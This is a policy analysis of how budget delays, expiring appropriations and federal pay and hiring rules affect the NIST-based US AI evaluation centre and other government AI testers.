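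Funding lapsed twice more in 2026, but neither lapse affected NIST because its full-year appropriation was already law. The first began in January and ended on 3 February. In the second, the Department of Homeland Security had no regular funding from 14 February until 30 April. Its agency CISA took on a share of the government's AI testing about a month later. Splitting the work among several agencies makes one lapse less likely to stop all of it, but it also allows a dispute over immigration or policing to interrupt part of an AI evaluation.

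### What budget delays cost

GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) examined how six agencies, including the FBI, the Food and Drug Administration and the Bureau of Prisons, managed under stopgap funding. GAO reviewed budget documents and interviewed officials. The officials said that they hired late, and that they repeated a good deal of work because they had to issue several short contracts or grants instead of one long one. The Bureau of Prisons said that delays in awarding building contracts had raised its costs.

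Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, reached similar conclusions in *The Costs of Budget Uncertainty* (2012), drawing on earlier research and interviews with current and former officials. He also included less visible losses, such as the time managers spend preparing for several possible budgets and the training they cancel while they wait.

This research shows how delay causes waste more convincingly than it shows how much. Officials were describing their own difficulties, and they had an interest in predictable funding. There is also no obvious comparison group, because a stopgap usually affects many agencies at once. Claims about cost are also part of the bargaining. To win an exception for the Tomahawk missile programme, the White House warned in its November list of a cancellation charge of up to $4.4 billion if Congress did not fund the programme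 by June 2027. The figure may still be right.

Another GAO study, *Federal Budget: Selected Agencies and Programs Used Strategies to Manage Constraints of Continuing Resolutions* (2022), supports the view that experienced agencies plan around stopgap funding. Officials can schedule large contracts for later in the fiscal year, when they are more likely to have a full appropriation, and use money left from earlier years until then. An office that expects a stopgap every autumn may lose very little by signing its main computing contract in April.

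NIST is well placed to handle late budgets because it has long experience of them and has an account whose money does not expire. For the centre's present work, a short stopgap budget probably means little more than some extra paperwork.

Planning helps less when a programme is growing. NIST expected its 34 new posts to provide 25 person-years of work in fiscal 2027. If the money arrived on 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year, and all 34 people started that day, they could provide only 17. In practice they would provide fewer, since hiring takes time and the spending plan might not be ready.

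The centre also cannot move its busiest period to the spring, because the companies choose when to release their models. If three of them released models in November, the centre would have to test all three with last year's staff. During a stopgap, NIST can still write the job descriptions, collect applications and draft the contracts, so that the centre needs only the money and a signature when Congress acts.

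## Do expiring budgets cause waste, and does that apply to AI evaluators?

When Congress passes a budget late, an agency with one-year money may have only a few months to commit it before it expires on 30 September. Critics of this "use it or lose it" rule say it pushes officials to buy things they do not much need. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this idea on US federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* Their working paper of the same title, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), gives more detail.

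### How a sensible agency comes to waste money

Liebman and Mahoney start with a simple economic model of an agency that cannot predict what it will need. The agency has a fixed budget, B, for the year. It spends x₁ in the first half and has x₂ = B − x₁ left for the second. It chooses x₁ to make this sum as large as possible:

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)]

The function v turns spending into value. Each further dollar adds less than the one before, partly because an agency pays for its best projects first and partly because its contracting staff have less time for each contract when they are busy. The numbers α₁ and α₂ measure how useful spending is in each half of the year. The agency knows α₁ when it chooses but doesn't yet know α₂, so it averages over the possible values of α₂. E denotes this average.

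The agency therefore saves some money in case the second half is busy. In a simpler version of the model, from Liebman and Mahoney's 2010 draft, the agency spends a share α₁ / (α₁ + average α₂) of its budget in the first half. If α is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in each half, the agency spends a third of its budget in a quiet first half and three-fifths in a busy one. That averages 47%, leaving 53% for the second half. The agency then spends everything left, even in a quiet second half, because it cannot keep the money. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when an extra dollar brings less value than it costs society.

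Suppose an AI testing office gets $10 million a year, and urgent tests of new models bring $3 of value for each dollar spent. These tests cost $4 million in the first half of the year. In the second half, they are equally likely to cost $4 million or $6 million, depending on how many models companies release. The office therefore has $2 million that it might need for urgent tests. It could spend that money early on a better practice network for hacking tests, which would be worth $3 million. If it waits and the second half is quiet, it has time only for a rushed equipment order in September, worth $1 million.

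| What the office does with the $2 million | Value in a busy year, $ million | Value in a quiet year, $ million | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buys the practice network early | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Holds the money back, and it expires in September | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Holds the money back, with carry-over | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Even when money expires, holding some back is the better choice on average. But if the year is quiet, the office pays $2 million for equipment worth $1 million, because it would otherwise get nothing for the money. With carry-over, it keeps the $2 million, buys the practice network early the next year and still has a reserve for the next busy spell.

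That gain disappears if Congress cuts the next budget by $2 million because the office had $2 million left. The office would then do better to order the equipment. Liebman and Mahoney prove more generally that an agency never carries money over if Congress can't commit to ignoring the balance when it sets the next budget.

### The September rush

Liebman and Mahoney looked for the predicted year-end rush in 14.6 million federal contracts, worth $2.6 trillion, from fiscal 2004 to 2009. They left out salaries, which are unlikely to surge in September because a new employee also costs money in later years. Agencies committed 8.7% of their contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

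The rush was largest for purchases with flexible timing. The last week accounted for 28.6% of spending on new buildings and 14.9% of spending on computer equipment, but only 5.3% for research and development and 0.7% for fuel. The law limits stockpiling because an agency must use each year's money for a genuine need of that year, so it can't order next year's petrol in late September.

A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the economists that the office got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, asking whether it could use some money in its remaining three hours. The working paper found 75% more last-day spending on small contracts in the Pacific time zone. In the online appendix to the 2017 article, the estimate behind that figure has a wider margin of error, and the difference could be due to chance.

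When Congress passed appropriations ten weeks late, the year-end rush got slightly worse, with the last month's share of annual contract spending rising by about one percentage point, from roughly 15%.

None of this proves waste, because officials can plan a September purchase months ahead.

### Are year-end projects worse?

To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the government's public ratings of 686 major IT projects, with a combined planned spending of $130 billion. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and combine cost, timeliness and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that scored below 4 accounted for 48.7% of the money in projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year, compared with 8.6% for projects that began during the rest of the year.

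A last-week project had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score, depending on which other factors the economists adjusted for. The working paper's abstract overstates this as "times more likely to be below the central value". If an event has a 50% probability and its odds rise 5.6-fold, its probability rises to 85%, which is 1.7 times as high. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article, gives the increase in odds as at least 2.3 times.

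A few very large projects account for much of the gap. The American Economic Association reports that 25.79% of last-week projects got the lowest ratings, against 3.04% of the others, but the working paper shows that these are shares of spending. By number of projects, the shares are 8.5% (only about eight projects) and 2.9%. When Liebman and Mahoney weighted every project equally, last-week projects had about 1.8 times the odds of a lower score.

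The gap also comes almost entirely from the information officers' judgements, as year-end projects did not score significantly worse on cost or punctuality. This may be because agencies can reset a project's targets after missing them, in which case the officer's judgement is the better guide. The economists found a gap among officers who had been at their agency for three years or less as well as among longer-serving ones, which suggests that officers were not simply marking projects down because they remembered a rushed start. They also found a similar gap when they compared year-end projects with others from the same contracting office, so careless offices that habitually buy late probably don't fully explain the lower scores.

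Year-end IT projects were probably worse on average, but how much worse is uncertain. Agencies may leave their weakest projects until September, or they may rush the contracts for good ones, and the ratings can't distinguish between these causes.

### The department that could keep its money

In 1992, the Justice Department got permission to move unused money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and similar purchases. It could then spend that money over as long as five years. If expiring budgets cause the September rush, the department's rush should have been smaller for IT than for its other purchases.

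Justice placed 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. For everything else, its share was 9.3%, slightly above the 8.5% elsewhere. This is good evidence that something specific to IT spending explains the gap, because a general difference in how Justice manages its contracts should have affected both kinds of purchase.

There is much less evidence on quality. Only one of Justice's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the department's highest score. In most of their tests, Liebman and Mahoney find a statistically significant difference between Justice and other agencies, but that result depends on a single project, and they urge caution.

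They estimated the value of carry-over by adjusting their economic model until it reproduced both the year-end rush and the drop in ratings, then letting the simulated agency keep its unused money. In the simulation, Congress could cut the agency's budget by about 13% without reducing the value of what it bought. A four-month grace period gave 90% of the benefit of full carry-over.

Both versions of the research give the 13% figure. With a different formula for the value of spending, the gain was 20.5% in the working paper and 16% in the 2017 appendix. The share of the benefit that an agency could get from two-year budgets fell from 70% to 64%. The published abstract omits both the 13% figure and the 2.2 to 5.6 range.

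The 13% is best treated as a rough guess because it depends on the assumptions that IT ratings fairly measure the quality of all federal contracts, that Congress leaves carried-over money alone, and that officials never put work off.

### Evidence from other countries

Some of the most direct evidence of waste comes from Germany, where budget rules in the 1980s and early 1990s led officials to place extra unemployed people in training at the end of the year. Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons (2016), in *End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects*, found that people who got a place only for budgetary reasons did not benefit, although training had modest long-run benefits for participants as a whole.

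British evidence casts doubt on Liebman and Mahoney's explanation that agencies rush to spend at the end of the year because they have been saving for emergencies. According to Baumann's working paper *Putting it off for later*, capital spending in the last month of the fiscal year was 1.91 times the monthly average in the UK and 3.06 times in Northern Ireland. If the explanation were right, agencies with the least predictable needs should have had the biggest rush. But according to Baumann's own summary, the biggest rush in Northern Ireland was in the departments with the least uncertainty.

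Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, instead blames procrastination, arguing that officials put off the work of finding and managing good projects until the end-of-year deadline. If this is right, letting departments carry money over would do little to stop the rush, and British experience seems to fit. Departments in Britain can carry over some of their capital budgets, yet they spent £17.3 billion of capital money in March 2024, twice that year's monthly average, according to *The end of year capital rush*, an article by the accountancy body ICAEW.

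The largest comparison, *December fever in public finance* (Eichenauer, 2016), covers 27 wealthy countries' contributions to World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. It found a year-end rush, but a much smaller one in countries with more effective bureaucracies, so better planning might help even where money expires. Eichenauer also suggests that these late payments may not be wasteful, because the World Bank can hold the money until it has a good project.

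*Do governments go Christmas shopping?*, a paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, reports no year-end spike in government spending in the United States, Finland or Poland. The US result can be consistent with the contract figures. Contracts made up only about 15% of federal spending in 2009, so steady payments for pensions, salaries and interest could easily hide a September rush in contracts.

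### NIST's money does not expire

NIST can carry over all uncommitted money in its research account, as Liebman and Mahoney recommend. The account's uncommitted balance grew from $51.2 million to $81.0 million during fiscal 2025. A manager at the US centre with $500,000 left in September has no legal reason to rush to spend it on chips.

Carry-over should suit an AI evaluator particularly well, because companies decide when to release their models. The centre has good reason to hold money back for a busy month, and with an account like NIST's, it can carry over any reserve left at the end of a quiet year instead of wasting it.

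The pressure to spend could still return inside NIST. Liebman and Mahoney point out that carry-over is of little benefit to a team that has to give its savings to the rest of the agency. If NIST's leaders collected unspent money each September and redistributed it, the centre's managers would face much the same choice as managers whose money expires. NIST reports the balance only for the account as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre keeps its savings.

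Contract records show that from 2004 to 2009, the Commerce Department as a whole did 5.6% of its contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, below the federal average of 8.7%. But it did 21.4% in the last month, above the average of 16.5%. These totals include bureaus whose money expires, so they are weak evidence about NIST.

### Why a quarter of the AI money was left over

NIST left $12.8 million of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal 2025, while two other technology programmes in the same account committed almost all of their funds.

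| NIST programme, $ million | Available in 2025 | Committed in 2025 | Share committed | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 38.2 | 75% | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum | 62.0 | 60.2 | 97% | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 40.2 | 98% | 57.4 | 38.0 |

Unfilled positions explain at most part of the AI underspending. NIST had 81 AI positions but got only 67 person-years of work from them, or 83%. The quantum and biotechnology programmes had the same percentage and still spent their money. Pay and benefits averaged about $238,000 per person-year across the three programmes, so the missing 14 person-years would have cost about $3.3 million, roughly a quarter of the unspent AI money. Slow hiring can also delay other spending, because a team needs people to design tests and supervise contracts.

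The late budget is not a good explanation either, because all three programmes had the same one.

One difference is that the AI programme was going through a political change. The centre got a new name and mission in June 2025, less than four months before the end of the fiscal year. Managers might reasonably have delayed contracts until they knew what the new leadership wanted. But the centre's annual budget was about $10 million, less than the gap, so even if it committed nothing, some of NIST's other AI work must have fallen short too.

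Officials may also have held money back on purpose, though a quarter of the budget would be a large reserve. Baumann's theory suggests that work may have slipped because NIST had no September deadline to force a decision. Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that expiring budgets can help by pushing slow projects forward. NIST does not explain the underspend in its budget request, and the published figures do not show the cause.

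NIST planned to catch up in fiscal 2026 by committing $70.0 million to AI, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. Most of the extra money seems to have been for outside work. Across the three programmes, planned spending on services from outside government rose from $8.6 million to $62.7 million, and grants rose from $11.6 million to $27.5 million. Pay rose only from $55.6 million to $59.8 million. The services figure falls to $10.9 million in the 2027 baseline, so budget staff may have used that line partly to hold money temporarily before assigning it.

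Carrying AI money over avoids a wasteful purchase, but it also delays work, a drawback that the worked example leaves out. The practice network in that example was worth just as much a year later, but a pre-release test is worth much less once the model is on sale. If the unspent $12.8 million meant that NIST skipped tests in 2025, spending it in 2026 would not fully make up for them.

### Do unspent balances invite cuts?

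Eichenauer notes a widespread fear among officials that Congress will treat leftover money as a sign that an agency needs less, but finds no evidence in earlier research to support that fear.

NIST's recent budgets don't support it either. Congress raised AI funding for fiscal 2026, right after the underspend, but this is weak evidence because members may not have known about the gap. The law passed in January 2026, and NIST's budget request with the 2025 figures came out in April. The administration's request is stronger evidence. In the same document that showed the underspend, the administration asked for a further increase for AI and proposed cutting the quantum and biotechnology programmes, which had used nearly all their money. Political priorities mattered more than spending rates here.

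Agencies can still draw criticism for keeping unspent money. In 2008, Republican Senator Tom Coburn attacked the Justice Department for rolling over money instead of returning it to taxpayers. Congress can also cancel an unspent balance by law, even in a no-year account.

The greater risk for the US centre may be to its planned growth. The administration wants to add $16.1 million to a programme that recently left $12.8 million uncommitted, and a sceptical appropriator could ask why the programme needs more. NIST could answer that it planned to use the uncommitted money in 2026, which will be much more convincing if the final 2026 figures show that it did.

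### Testers whose money does expire

Several of the centre's partners have less time to spend their money. Most operating money at CISA, the Treasury's central offices and the National Institutes of Health normally lasts one year. Defence operating money usually lasts one year too, and defence research money lasts two. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but its budget is classified, so outsiders cannot see how much of its AI testing faces a September spending deadline. The Energy Department is more like NIST, with no-year money in its main science and nuclear weapons accounts.

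The contract data roughly fit this pattern. Liebman and Mahoney found that the share of spending in the last week was 12.2% at Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health. It was 9.6% at the Treasury, 9.4% at Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and 8.6% at Defense. Energy's share was only 4.0%, but its large, continuing contracts to run laboratories could also explain that. These figures are all from before 2010, long before any of these departments tested frontier models.

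An AI tester whose one-year budget expires on 30 September faces the problem in Liebman and Mahoney's theory, because it cannot know how many models will arrive before then. If it has money left in the last week, chips will be easier to buy than a well-designed biology study. The chips might be useful for years, so buying them in September is not necessarily wasteful, but a tester that needed a virologist would have spent its reserve on the wrong thing. If a company then offered a new model on 1 October, the tester would have to pay for the tests from the new year's budget, which might be only stopgap funding.

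The centre can also receive expiring money from other agencies. Suppose CISA pays NIST for hacking tests under the Economy Act, a general law on work that one agency does for another. CISA's deadline still applies to that money. If NIST has not done the work or signed a contract for it by 30 September, NIST has to release the unused money, and CISA cannot commit that money to new tests the next year.

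## Can civil service pay and hiring rules bring in people able to test frontier models?

NIST cannot pay most of its scientists more than $197,200 a year. Leading AI companies often pay higher salaries than that, and they also give employees shares. Congress has created several ways for agencies to bypass the federal pay scale and its slow hiring process, but the results have been mixed.

### How NIST sets a salary

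The General Schedule sets pay for most federal office workers on a scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) adds a percentage for local wage levels. In 2026 the addition is 17.06% in places without their own rate (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-RUS*) and 46.34% around San Francisco (FEDweek, *Salary Table 2026-SF*).

Base pay plus the local addition may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, which is $197,200 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version of the scale, shows that in Dallas the cap limits pay only at the top three steps of grade 15. Around San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, it limits pay at the top eight. The local addition therefore helps least in recruiting the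 senior people those companies also want.

NIST has had its own pay system since the late 1980s. It puts staff in five pay bands, each wider than a General Schedule grade. Managers can start a recruit anywhere in the band and give bigger raises for better work, but the $197,200 ceiling still applies. NIST's 2026 pay chart for Washington lists $121,785 to $187,093 for non-supervisory scientists in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 for those in band V.

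In its budget request, NIST assumed salaries of $143,913 for the US centre's new AI scientists in band IV and $169,279 for those in band V. The first figure is about a third of the way up its band, and the second is at the bottom. NIST could therefore offer a strong candidate up to $43,000 more in band IV or $28,000 more in band V. Paying the maximum in all 29 new scientific and technical posts would add about $1.1 million a year before benefits, or 7% of the increase NIST requested.

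People hired near the top of their pay band soon run out of room for raises. GAO's 2023 audit, *Improved Workforce Planning Needed to Address Recruitment and Retention Challenges*, found that 978 of NIST's 2,278 scientific and technical staff had already reached the top of their band.

President Trump told Congress in a late August letter that he plans to give most civilian staff no raise in January 2027 (Herrington, *Trump Plans to Freeze Civilian Federal Worker Pay for Next Year*, 2026). Without the letter, a legal formula would have raised base pay by 3.1%, according to MeriTalk. Trump wrote that the freeze would not harm recruitment or retention. Government Executive (2026) reported inflation of 3.3%, so a frozen salary would lose about that much of its value in a year. Unions have asked Congress for a raise of at least 3.8% (Federal News Network, *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump's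 federal pay freeze*, 2026). Trump made a similar plan a year earlier but changed course, and staff got a 1% raise for 2026.

Giving the 3.8% raise to the centre's 34 new posts would cost about $188,000 a year. The raise would do little to attract an engineer with another offer twice as high, but a freeze could well drive out people who already work at NIST. The pay ceiling normally rises with the General Schedule, so a freeze would probably keep it at $197,200 too.

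### What other employers pay

In GAO's audit, hiring managers at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory said candidates could earn $25,000 more a year elsewhere. Managers at NIST's materials laboratory said companies could pay specialists in AI and machine learning three times as much. These estimates came from managers who wanted more money for hiring, but competition for AI researchers has grown a great deal since GAO finished the audit in February 2023.

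Visa applications give firmer figures because American employers must state the salary when sponsoring a foreign worker. Business Insider reported in 2025 that base salaries in recent filings averaged $292,115 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. The new band V scientists would start at about 58% of the OpenAI average and 44% of the Anthropic average. The samples are small and mix people who build models with people who test them.

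Stock awards make the pay gap much wider. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, though a few very large awards probably raise that average, and shares can fall in value. NIST has nothing similar to offer. It budgets 35% of salary for benefits, which would bring total compensation for a job with a $169,279 salary to about $229,000.

A fairer comparison may be with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and has no shares to offer staff. It has advertised research posts at roughly $250,000 to $450,000. NIST would compete with METR for nearly the same people to do nearly the same work, and even the bottom of that range is well above the federal pay ceiling.

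The pay gap is probably much smaller for the other specialists an evaluator needs. Few virologists or chemists have offers from AI companies, and $169,279 compares well with many university salaries. The pay ceiling mainly makes it harder to hire AI engineers and expert hackers.

### Does pay decide who joins and who stays?

Federal pay is low only for some workers. *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (Congressional Budget Office, 2024) compares federal staff with private-sector workers of similar education, occupation and experience.

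| Highest qualification | Federal wages compared with private | Federal wages and benefits compared with private |
|---|---:|---:|
| High school or less | 17% higher | 40% higher |
| Bachelor's degree | 10% lower | 5% higher |
| Professional degree or doctorate | 29% lower | 22% lower |

The federal government pays its least educated workers more than the market does and its most educated workers less. An agency that evaluates AI recruits mostly from the most educated group, in the bottom row of the table. The averages for that group also include doctors, lawyers and scientists in other fields, so they understate the gap for AI researchers. Benefits also count for less with these researchers, because much of the value is in a pension that takes five years to earn. An engineer who plans to test models for two years would not get it.

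Compressed pay seems to affect who works for the government. George Borjas found in *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector* (2003) that the public sector had more trouble attracting and keeping skilled workers as their private pay rose relative to public pay.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring development workers for poor areas. They randomly chose some recruitment sites to advertise 5,000 pesos a month and the others to advertise 3,750. The higher salary drew applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and had earned more in earlier jobs, and they were no less motivated by public service. People offered the job at the higher salary were also more likely to accept it.

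The evidence from Mexico is good evidence against the worry that higher pay attracts the wrong sort of public servant, but it is weaker evidence about AI testers. In Mexico, a raise of a third turned a fair local wage into a good one. Raising a salary of $187,093 by a third would bring it to about $249,000, which is still less than the average salary in OpenAI's visa filings.

Many people take a pay cut for work they believe in. In 2024 the centre hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its work on AI safety. The job also has benefits besides pay, such as early access to models from five competing companies, while an employee of one company would normally see only its own. Government experience is also valuable afterwards. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, moved to Anthropic in 2025.

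GAO has found that agencies can use their mission to recruit people. This is harder for NIST. Its recruitment manager told GAO that it was hard to attract people who had never heard of the agency, and other managers said that some candidates did not find measurement and standards work compelling. Testing frontier models should be easier to recruit for. Agencies can also offer benefits in place of salary. *Hiring for the Future of the Science and Technology Enterprise*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the help with student debt that the National Institutes of Health gives scientists.

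Recent decisions have weakened this case for joining. The centre has stopped publishing, which is how researchers build reputations, and a tester who joined for the mission has had several directors in a year. ABC News reported in November that people had left the centre, but did not say how many or why.

Relying on later career value to attract testers also has drawbacks. If testers accept low pay because they expect a company job in two years, the centre will keep losing people just as they get good at the work. Some may also hesitate to write a harsh report about a likely future employer.

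### Paying above the scale

NIST already has legal ways to exceed its normal salaries.

| Type of post | Top salary in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---:|---|
| Band IV scientist, no supervisory duties | $187,093 | Top of the band |
| Band V scientist | $197,200 | General federal ceiling |
| Senior scientific or professional post | $228,000 | OPM controls the number of posts |
| Critical position pay | $253,100 | 800 posts across the government, with OPM approval for each |

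Senior scientific posts pay up to $209,600, or $228,000 at agencies whose appraisal system OPM has certified, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*. NIST puts average pay and benefits for its senior scientists at $290,157, which implies an average salary of about $215,000. So NIST does pay some people above the ordinary ceiling, but it has few such posts. They were designed for eminent scientists in mid or late career, so a brilliant 28-year-old engineer might not qualify.

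Agencies can also pay a bonus to recruit or keep someone, usually up to 25% of salary for each year the person agrees to stay. For most staff, salary and bonuses together may not exceed $253,100 in a calendar year. A band V scientist at the salary ceiling who got a full 25% bonus would earn $246,500, close to the bottom of METR's range. So in principle, NIST could nearly compete for some testers without a change in the law.

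NIST makes limited use of its power to pay retention bonuses. Hiring managers told GAO that approval for the bonuses was hard to get because budgets were tight, and that staff sometimes left while NIST was deciding. NIST also did not track how often it offered the bonuses or whether they worked. GAO recommended in 2023 that it track both, and NIST still listed the recommendation as open in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

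Agencies across the government have seven broadly available kinds of special payment, and Nextgov's *GAO* (2021) reported that nobody knew how effective those were either. At the cybersecurity agency CISA, the inspector general found that bonuses meant to keep scarce cyber experts had gone to staff without critical cyber backgrounds (FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*). Managers with a fixed bonus budget might find it easier to give many people small bonuses than to give one engineer $49,000.

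### Hiring outside the normal competition

Ordinary federal hiring requires a public notice, a check of minimum qualifications, a ranking of candidates and preference for military veterans. Direct hiring removes the ranking and the preference, so an agency can appoint any qualified applicant after giving public notice. OPM allows this where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and in December 2023 it extended direct hiring to several kinds of AI post across the government. NIST also has its own direct-hire power for critical scientific posts, but none of these powers raises the salary.

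Agencies can also appoint people for a limited time outside the competitive service when a normal competition is impractical. NIST's main scheme of this kind brings in postdoctoral researchers for up to two years. Between 2017 and 2021, NIST kept on 124 of 271 of them, a good rate, but applications to NIST fell by about 30% between 2015 and 2021. The scheme has also brought in very few computing staff, supplying only 1.9% of new hires in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, compared with 23.6% in its physics laboratory.

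NIST can also hire researchers for fixed terms of up to six years. Managers told GAO that most candidates preferred permanent jobs, but a short term might suit someone who wanted to spend two years in government and then return to industry.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a state government or an eligible non-profit can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The person can stay on the home employer's payroll, even at a salary above the federal ceiling, and the agency can reimburse some or all of the cost. The National Science Foundation has long filled many of its programme director posts this way. For-profit companies are not eligible, so OpenAI could not lend an engineer, but a university could lend a professor and METR might be able to lend a tester. A small non-profit might not be willing to lose a scarce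 specialist for two years.

NIST also relies heavily on people it does not employ. In 2022 it had about 3,800 associates, including guest researchers and contractors, compared with about 3,400 staff. Using associates lets NIST bring in skills without filling a federal post, but it still needs enough experts of its own to judge their work.

The newest route is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years, most of them early in their careers, on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies agreed to help with training and to consider participants for jobs afterwards, and some would let managers take leave to join. The programme could do much of the centre's work of finding candidates. But its top salary is about the same as NIST's, and a thousand people spread across the government would leave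 few for any one office. Early-career engineers could build test software, but designing a test of whether a model can attack a power grid requires years of experience.

### The cyber pay system at Homeland Security

If the ordinary rules are the main obstacle, an agency exempt from them should hire quickly. In December 2014, Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, to create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity experts. DHS designed its own job categories, skills tests and pay scale, with pay normally capped at the Vice President's salary, then $255,800.

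The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took almost seven years to design its cyber talent management system. In September 2019 it was still preparing to launch the system, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019). The system opened in November 2021 with a goal of 150 hires in the first fiscal year. With a month of that year left, the department had made four (Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022)). By April 2023 the total was 80 (Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023)).

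By a later count, the department had made 345 job offers and had 189 people at work. Eric Hysen, its chief information officer, said the system had taken too long to launch and hiring had been slower than expected (ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*). The first hire took six months. The department's inspector general later counted several hundred hires since 2021, compared with an estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

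Better pay was clearly not enough. Homeland Security could ignore the old rules but had to write new ones, and for seven years it got no extra staff from them. Candidates then had to pass unfamiliar tests and a background check. Poor planning on paper doesn't seem to explain the result. In a January 2025 report, GAO compared five departments' planning for cyber staff and found that Homeland Security fully met 14 of the 15 practices it looked for. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, fully met three.

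Pay may still have mattered in this case. The inspector general listed lower pay than the private sector among the department's difficulties in hiring cyber and AI staff, along with inconsistent hiring practices and complex clearance requirements. A few hundred experts may also be more than the department would have hired under the General Schedule, though nobody has measured this.

By contrast, NIST itself exceeded its hiring target for the two new offices it set up to run the CHIPS Act's semiconductor programme. The act gave the Commerce Department $50 billion in August 2022 to support the industry. The offices aimed to fill 135 posts by the end of September 2023 and had made 149 hires by 11 September, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024). The total reached 187 by January 2024.

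The CHIPS Act gave NIST special authority to appoint 25 scientific, engineering and professional staff, and NIST used direct hiring for others. NIST also assigned four personnel specialists and three assistants to work only on CHIPS hiring, with three more specialists in reserve. It held regular progress meetings and tracked priorities on a spreadsheet.

These offices hired as many people in about a year as Homeland Security's system did in more than two, not counting that system's seven years of preparation. This was partly because they needed many finance and programme staff, who are easier to find than expert hackers. They also still had 97 vacancies in January 2024, and the inspector general criticised them for not assessing which skills they lacked. Even so, filling 34 posts at the centre would be a much smaller job than filling 149. If NIST gave the centre one or two full-time recruiters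 and senior officials treated its vacancies as urgent, the ordinary hiring rules would probably not hold it back for long, but it might still struggle to find enough good AI engineers at a salary of $197,200.

### Between the offer and the first day

OPM's standard model of federal hiring has 14 steps, according to a GAO report on Homeland Security, and OPM's target for completing them is 80 days. The recent government average has been around 100 days. Totals for individual agencies can be hard to interpret because the starting point varies. Some parts of Homeland Security start counting when an application arrives and others when the job is first advertised, according to FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff*.

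A hundred days is long enough to lose a candidate, since an AI company can make an offer in a few weeks. Some of the delay at NIST comes from its own choices. The Commerce Department lets applicants finish their degrees after applying, but NIST asks for proof of the degree when they apply, because some candidates never graduate. One manager told GAO that this made it impossible to offer a job in the autumn to a student graduating in the spring, so companies could make an offer first.

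Location rules can deter even more candidates. NIST got 52 applications for a job that required working in the office, and 204 when it advertised the same job as "location negotiable". Flexible location would be a cheap way to compete with companies in San Francisco, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal staff back to the office full time.

Some testers also need a security clearance. A top-secret clearance typically took around eight months in 2024, and applicants generally have to be American citizens, which rules out many AI researchers working in the United States. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, so a new engineer can start on much of its work without a clearance. Clearances will matter more if the centre's staff join the classified testing under the June executive order. Agencies can shorten the wait by accepting each other's background checks, but GAO has had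 to press Homeland Security to keep better track of when it does this.

Anyone who comes from an AI company may also have a conflict of interest. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that could affect their financial interests, including shares held by a spouse or young child. An exemption covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved, but no shares in a private company.

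Suppose an engineer leaves a private AI company with $500,000 in shares and joins the centre. The engineer can sell the shares, seek a waiver or stay away from that company's models. Selling may be difficult if the company restricts sales. Staying away would mean not testing the models of one of the five American developers that have agreements with the centre, and perhaps also missing tests that compare them with a rival's. A separate ethics rule generally keeps new officials off matters involving a former employer for a year, which is half of a two-year appointment.

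The government can reduce this loss by letting officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell, but it can't replace the shares that the engineer would have earned by staying. These rules make it harder to hire the people who know most about frontier models, but there is a good case for keeping them. The centre's tests could change a company's value by billions of dollars, and few people would trust a favourable report from a tester who owned shares in that company.

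### The 2025 dismissals

Federal jobs have traditionally made up for lower pay with security. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary staff, who are in their first year or two in a post and have fewer legal protections. In February, NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss about 500. This particularly threatened the US centre, because it had begun hiring only in 2024 and most of its staff were new.

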